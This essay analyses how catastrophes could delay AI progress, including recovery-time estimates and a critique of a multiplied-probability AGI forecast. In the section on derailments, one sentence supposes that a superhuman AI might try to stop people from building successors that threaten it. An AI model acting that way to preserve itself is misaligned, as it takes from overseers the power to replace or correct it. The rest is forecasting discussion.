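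Even if people survived a catastrophe, they would need to rebuild industry before they could develop AI. In a later post, Rodriguez estimates how long this would take if survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, since people invented it independently in several regions. The return of industry is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. She takes 10,000 years as the average wait between farming and industry, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. She then divides the average by 3 to 90 because survivors would have leftover tools, books and institutions, which gives 100 to 3,700 years. If the Industrial Revolution had only a 10% chance of happening as soon as it did, her estimate rises to 1,000 to 33,000 years.

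These ranges are too narrow because they account for her doubt about the speed-up but not the spread around the 10,000-year average. Combining the ends of both ranges widens the more hopeful estimate to between about six years and 10,000 years. She calls one part of the speed-up, a factor of five to ten for surviving institutions and values, very speculative. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong.

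Other guesses about recovery time are just as far apart. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez's best guess was a couple of thousand years at most. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse, says recovery could take centuries. One reader of Rodriguez's draft expected that in most cases survivors would have twentieth-century technology within ten years.

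The disagreement comes partly from different starting points and goals. Jehn (2024) points out that recovery time depends on how complex society was, how much it lost and what level it is trying to regain. For AI, that level is unusually high. About 250 years passed between the first cotton mills and the first chips made with extreme-ultraviolet light. Even at ten times that speed, a society that had just industrialised would need 25 years to make such chips.

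A surviving society would also need enough people to staff a chip industry and buy its products. Rodriguez calculates that a population reduced by 90% could recover in 100 years at the fastest growth rate on record, 2.2% a year, or in about 240 years at a slower rate that she associates with farming societies. Even the slower rate looks too fast. Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its people to the Black Death and took two centuries to replace them. Even if the loss was half, the top of that range, a population growing back at the same rate would take about 660 years to recover from a 90% loss.

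### Whether a collapse could be permanent

The usual argument for permanent stagnation is that people have already burned the most accessible coal. The researcher Lewis Dartnell concluded that industrialising without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult", according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of MacAskill's book. Small populations can also lose skills, since most pupils are worse than their teacher and a small group produces few who are better. Rodriguez has become somewhat more worried about stagnation since her draft, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming difficult for a very long time.

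However, survivors could use charcoal and hydropower, melt down scrap metal from cities and copy surviving machines. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but survivors could salvage them. Rodriguez also doubts that people would reject technology for good, because every surviving group would have to agree. This argument is weaker for AI alone, because people who blamed AI for the catastrophe could rebuild the rest of industry without it.

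Survivors would have plenty of time to recover if natural disasters were the only threat to them. Humans and their close ancestors have existed for so long that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. Rodriguez uses this figure to estimate a 97% to 99.99% chance of eventual recovery. The estimate assumes that recovery is only a matter of time, so it can't be used to answer the objection about coal.

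None of these estimates allows for help from AI. A small open-weight model can run on a solar-powered laptop, and people could use it to learn how to make fertiliser or repair a generator for as long as the laptop works. Nobody has tested how much this would speed up recovery.

### Engineered pandemics, solar storms and eruptions

An engineered disease could kill far more people than COVID-19 without damaging any buildings. In November 2021, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus implied a 0.6% chance that one would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the chance is about 0.15% by 2045. If deaths were distributed evenly, a disease that killed 95% of people would leave TSMC with about 4,000 of its more than 80,000 employees, and its suppliers would lose the same share of theirs.

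A severe solar storm can send currents through long power lines and damage transformers. In 1989 one blacked out Quebec for nine hours. The physicist Pete Riley estimated in 2012 that there was a 12% chance of a storm like the one in 1859, the strongest on record, within ten years, but Moriña and colleagues put the figure below 2% in 2019. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that such a storm could leave 20–40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. Companies could move some AI work to data centres elsewhere, so the storm would probably delay AI progress by months.

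Large eruptions cool the climate in much the same way as soot. Cassidy and Mani estimated in 2022 that an eruption like Tambora's in 1815 has a one in six chance of happening this century. Tambora's eruption ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next summer. A similar eruption today would raise food prices and perhaps cause famine in poor countries, but it would not stop chip production unless the volcano was close to a fab. Eruptions ten times larger happen roughly once every 17,000 years.

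### Months, decades or generations

The length of the delay depends mostly on whether an undamaged industrial region is left to help the others. Hiroshima had some trains running again within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population within a decade, though according to MacAskill's notes, services were limited and some had been outside the blast area. The city could also draw supplies from the rest of Japan. With American aid after the war, West German industry regained its pre-war output in about five years, and Japanese incomes regained their pre-war level in about ten.

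If a war destroyed the chip industry in East Asia and much of the United States, general recovery might take about a decade. Restoring the most advanced chips could take longer, since ASML needed about twenty years to commercialize the extreme-ultraviolet lithography used to make them. Developers could manage with less advanced chips, though, because TSMC made Nvidia's A100, reportedly used to train GPT-4, without that technology. A delay of 10 to 30 years in reaching human-level AI seems a reasonable guess.

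| Event | Examples | Delay to human-level AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock that leaves industry intact | COVID-19, an eruption like Tambora's | Up to about a year | Records of past shocks |
| Loss of major industrial regions | Nuclear strikes on East Asia and the United States | 10–30 years | Post-war recoveries, and guesses about chips |
| Worldwide collapse | The largest nuclear war, a disease that kills 95% of people | A century or more | Conjecture |

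For forecasts covering the next few decades, the probability of a collapse matters much more than whether it would last 100 years or 10,000. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave a 1% chance.

Even if every such war permanently ended AI research, the experts' 5% chance of war would lower the Astral Codex Ten forecast of AGI by 2045 only from 75% to about 74%, because AI would often arrive before the war. The median date would be about a month later. The true effect is probably smaller, since a war could kill 10 million people and leave the chip industry intact. But long periods of peace are weak evidence that the risk is low. MacAskill's notes cite a calculation that even with a 2% chance of a major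 war every year, a seventy-year period would have a one in four chance of being peaceful.

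## One forecast that multiplies all the delays together

Most timeline forecasts either leave interruptions out or fold them into a single date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave each main kind of interruption its own probability and multiplied the probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. The paper was an entry in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in forecasting tournaments.

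### The definition and the ten steps

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot body, and they required such systems to be widely used by 2043. A machine could be as intelligent as a person, write best-selling books and advise governments, and still not count if it was too expensive to replace most workers. Human-level AI is a much less demanding standard, since it covers only intellectual work and has no limit on cost.

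They then listed ten things that must all go right. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make good robots cheaply and in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
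| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |

The first five probabilities, which concern technology and production, multiply to about 1.1%, so someone who accepted them but thought derailment was impossible would still conclude that transformative AGI by 2043 was very unlikely. The five derailment probabilities multiply to 38%, which reduces the final result by a factor of about 2.7. The estimate for running costs alone reduces it sixfold.

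### Reasons for the derailment estimates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did the most work on war, starting with other people's forecasts. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. At the same yearly rate, the chance over fifteen years is 36%. A rough reading of polls of international relations experts implied as much as 71%. Metaculus forecasts of a war between great powers ranged from about 20% to 45%.

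From these figures they leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% for any severe war, because a country that sees a rival approaching AGI has a motive to attack before it is too late. They thought such a war would have a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, which gives

1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

The superforecasters' five-year forecast period ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan. They had given an 86% chance of no war, so this outcome is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic.

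The 70% for regulation is closer to a guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that machines that think and talk would make people fear for their jobs and governments fear for their security. They pointed to technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning, heritable gene editing and, in the United States from 2013 to 2017, genetic tests sold directly to consumers. Still, they thought the economic benefits of AI would probably outweigh these fears.

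They also gave a 10% chance that AI would slow its own development. An expensive but superhuman system might warn people that further development was too dangerous, or it might try to stop them from building successors that threatened it. This would do little to delay human-level AI, because a system whose advice could stop the industry would probably be at human level already.

For pandemics, they combined a 5% chance of derailment by a natural disease with a 5% chance for an engineered one. They cite a study that estimates about an 18% chance of a disease as deadly as the 1918 influenza appearing within twenty years. If most of the natural risk comes from diseases of that size, more than a quarter of them would have to delay AGI past 2043 to produce the 5% figure. That seems rather high, given that COVID-19, which was about a tenth as deadly by their figures, did not visibly slow AI progress.

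The forecast puts the chance of a technology-slowing depression at 10% over twenty years, based on one such depression in about 200 years of American history. It assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI beyond that period, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding such a delay. During the Great Depression, American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One critic replied that papers, patents and the size of AI models had shown no obvious slowdown after later financial crises, and guessed that only one depression in ten would derail AGI, which would raise the 95% to 99%.

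### Objections to multiplying

Several critics accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplying the results. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver imagined six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

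Multiplication itself is valid, even for events that tend to happen together, as long as each probability takes the earlier successes into account:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

It is hard to imagine a world in which A has already happened. For example, AI good enough to do most human work would attract enormous investment in chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and Sanders said that without the earlier successes their estimate for chips and power would have been much lower than 46%. But small errors in the same direction grow quickly when multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of their estimates, capped at 100%, raises the result from 0.4% to 2.3%.

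In their defence, they applied the same method to the year 2100 and got 41%, so multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps doesn't always produce a tiny number. Their probabilities for 2043 could still be wrong, because a forecaster can underestimate how much earlier successes help later steps when the deadline is short, but has little room to do so when it is long.

Another objection is that a war or a depression would delay AGI rather than prevent it, so a forecaster should add up the delays instead of multiplying chances of survival. Sanders answered that the terms already measure the chance of a delay past 2043, and that he expected most wars and pandemics to cause no such delay. This reply is fair for a single deadline, but the method cannot account for two delays, each too short to matter alone, that together push AGI past the deadline. It also gives no new arrival date.

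The forecast may count the risk of regulation twice. Strict rules would slow the invention of algorithms and the construction of power plants, so a world that has achieved both has probably avoided strict rules. Sanders clarified that the first five terms describe progress without derailments, and the others give the chance that nothing derails it. That separation would remove the overlap, but the forecast doesn't maintain it. Its explanation of the 46% chance of building enough power plants mentions strict AI regulation and the difficulty of getting regulators to cooperate, so that figure already includes some of the risk counted again later.

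The estimate for war has a similar problem. A world that has expanded chip production enormously would probably have factories in many countries, so losing Taiwan would matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they may have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. If a severe war had a 40% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, instead of 75%, the chance of avoiding derailment by war would rise to 84% and the product of all five terms would rise from 0.38 to 0.45. The final answer would rise only from 0.40% to 0.48%.

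A war might also speed AI up if governments responded with a crash programme. One critic thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely. The ten steps give every harmful effect its own term but have no terms for helpful ones. Another critic therefore added three events that could put AGI back on schedule: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom. The overall estimate rises from 0.4% to more than 14% if each event has a 5% chance, and to about 3% if each has a 1% chance.

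Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable. But the 5% figures are no better supported than his. If the technology would otherwise be decades late, as his first five estimates imply, a boom or a race would need to have a far larger effect than a derailment does. The comparison mainly shows how fragile a very small estimate is, because one overlooked route with a 3% chance adds more than all the routes in the original calculation.

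### What has happened to the technical estimates

Progress since 2023 has made parts of the technical case out of date. The production estimates are the easiest to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven possible requirements, from under 100,000 wafers and one gigawatt to over a billion wafers and 10,000 gigawatts. They treated each as equally likely and guessed the chance that the industry would meet it in time. For a million wafers and ten gigawatts, they guessed 86%. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, so the industry passed that power requirement within about three years.

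Chip production has grown quickly too. They estimated that the world made about two million wafers a year with its best process in 2022. TSMC now aims to make about that many with its 3nm process alone. They also described 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales as "blistering". At that rate, sales would have grown from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $62 billion in the year to July 2026. Sales actually reached $89 billion in a single quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026), though part of that increase reflects higher prices.

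Yet this progress hardly changes the 46%. If the three lowest levels are now certain, the average rises only to 48%, because they were nearly certain before. The estimate depends on the higher levels. For the average to reach 60%, the chance of reaching ten million wafers and 100 gigawatts would have to rise from 34% to 90%, and the chance of reaching the next level from 3% to 30%.

The 16% for running costs now looks the most doubtful. It starts from an estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. For $25 an hour, a company can rent roughly ten H100s, which together perform at most about 10^16 operations a second. If AGI needs as much computing power as the brain is estimated to have, it is still 10,000 to 100,000 times too expensive.

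Language models suggest that AGI may need far less computing than the brain estimate. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 2 × 10^13 operations a second, at least five million times fewer than the brain estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put an 80% chance on AGI needing between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and ten thousand times as much. Developers no longer publish the size of their best models, but models of roughly this scale already write software and solve hard mathematics problems, so the brain was a poor guide to how much computing such work needs. Work that models still can't do might need much more. Even in research, METR found AI better value than people only on small budgets.

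The estimate for fast learning has held up better for some skills than for others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills require years of trial and error in the real world, where developers can't run a million attempts at once. Reinforcement learning has since brought rapid gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. It has done less for work like managing a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear. Their main example was driving. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but Waymo took well over a decade to reach that point.

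Robots have improved as well. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still listed walking as an unsolved problem, but in April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in two hours and forty minutes, with three battery changes. Cheap robots that can do most manual jobs don't exist yet. Nobody knows whether today's methods are enough for nearly all human work, but the forecast's 60% chance of finding sufficient algorithms by 2043 seems low now that models complete software tasks that take people many hours.

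Human-level AI doesn't require most of these steps. Without robots, the cost limit and mass production, only algorithms and learning remain, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% before derailments and 9% after them. If both of those estimates rise to 90%, the chance is 81% before derailments and 31% after. Derailments still divide the result by 2.7, but they now remove 50 percentage points, compared with less than one in the full forecast, so a forecaster needs to know more about interruptions when the technology is likely to succeed in time.

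### Less time for something to go wrong

If the technology is progressing faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, their 0.38 probability of avoiding derailment is too low. They assumed that AGI, if it came by 2043, would most likely come in the last five years before that date, so a delay of a few years would push it past the deadline. They advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks.

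A simple way to do so is to spread the risk evenly over the twenty years. If h is the yearly rate of derailment, the chance of avoiding it for t years is e^(−ht). Setting this to 0.377 for twenty years gives

h = −ln(0.377) / 20 ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9% a year. Regulation and war contribute about 1.8 points each, AI-caused delay and pandemics about half a point each, and depressions a quarter of a point.

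| Years until AI would otherwise arrive | Chance of derailment first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 62% |

If the yearly risk is constant, which it probably isn't, somebody who expects human-level AI in five years should therefore consider derailment roughly a third as likely as somebody who expects it in twenty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that approaching AGI would itself provoke regulation and war, in which case those risks depend more on how advanced AI is than on how many years pass. If they depended only on how advanced AI is, they would be as large in a five-year forecast as in a twenty-year one, and the total chance of derailment within five years would be 54% instead of 22%. That is an extreme case, since governments would also have less time to pass laws or prepare an attack.

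The calculation also treats every derailment as equally serious. A three-year delay would make AGI miss the deadline if it would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2032. At 4.9% a year, the chance of avoiding derailment from 2023 to 2100 would be about 2%, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own figures for that period multiply to 72%, because civilisation would have decades to recover from a war or a depression. The yearly rate is best understood as the risk of an interruption lasting a few years, not the risk that AI never arrives.

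### What current forecasts assume about interruptions

Before applying any such risk to a forecast, a reader has to check whether the forecast already includes it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out laws and pauses meant to slow developers down, and arguably wars too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of time horizons at 4–4.5 months. In the group's Plan A scenario, from July, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't agree to slow down, though a date in a scenario is not a median estimate.

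The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel used a high standard for AGI, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

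The experts' 2050 date therefore leaves out futures in which AGI does not arrive this century, including any in which a catastrophe prevents it. Counting those futures lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% and moves the overall median past 2050. The 40% is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may not describe any one person's view. The 2050 date should already account for delays that still allow AGI before 2100.

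Metaculus simply asks forecasters when AI will reach a milestone. In July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The second milestone includes passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car, so it is not quite human-level AI either. Nobody told the forecasters to ignore wars or new laws, so their dates should allow for both.

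| Forecast | Latest date | What it assumes | How to adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2030 for superintelligence, in a scenario without an agreement | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Add the risk of delays |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Multiply probabilities by 0.8 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | No special condition | Leave it alone |

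Much of the twenty-year gap between the earliest and latest dates comes from different definitions and from disagreement about the technology. Assumptions about interruptions are unlikely to explain more than a few years of it.

To add a delay to a forecast that excludes one, let F(t) be the original chance of arrival by date t, d the length of the delay, and q the chance that the interruption comes before AI does. Only arrivals due in the last d years before t can move past it, so the new chance is

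F(t) − q × [F(t) − F(t − d)]

Suppose a forecast made at the end of 2026 gives a 25% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2032 if nothing interrupts progress. Suppose also that an interruption would last three years and has a yearly risk of 4.9%. Without an interruption, AI due between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032 would arrive after about four and a half years on average, so q, the chance that an interruption comes first, is about 20%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 falls to 50% − 0.20 × 25%, or 45%. If the original forecast keeps rising at the same pace after 2032, the median date becomes about eight months later.

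A much longer interruption would lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 only a little further, to about 43%, because there are few years in which one could delay AI that would otherwise arrive before 2030. It would lower the chances for later dates more. The yearly risk is the least certain part of this calculation, and readers who reject Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate can substitute their own. At half the yearly rate, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 would be about 47%.
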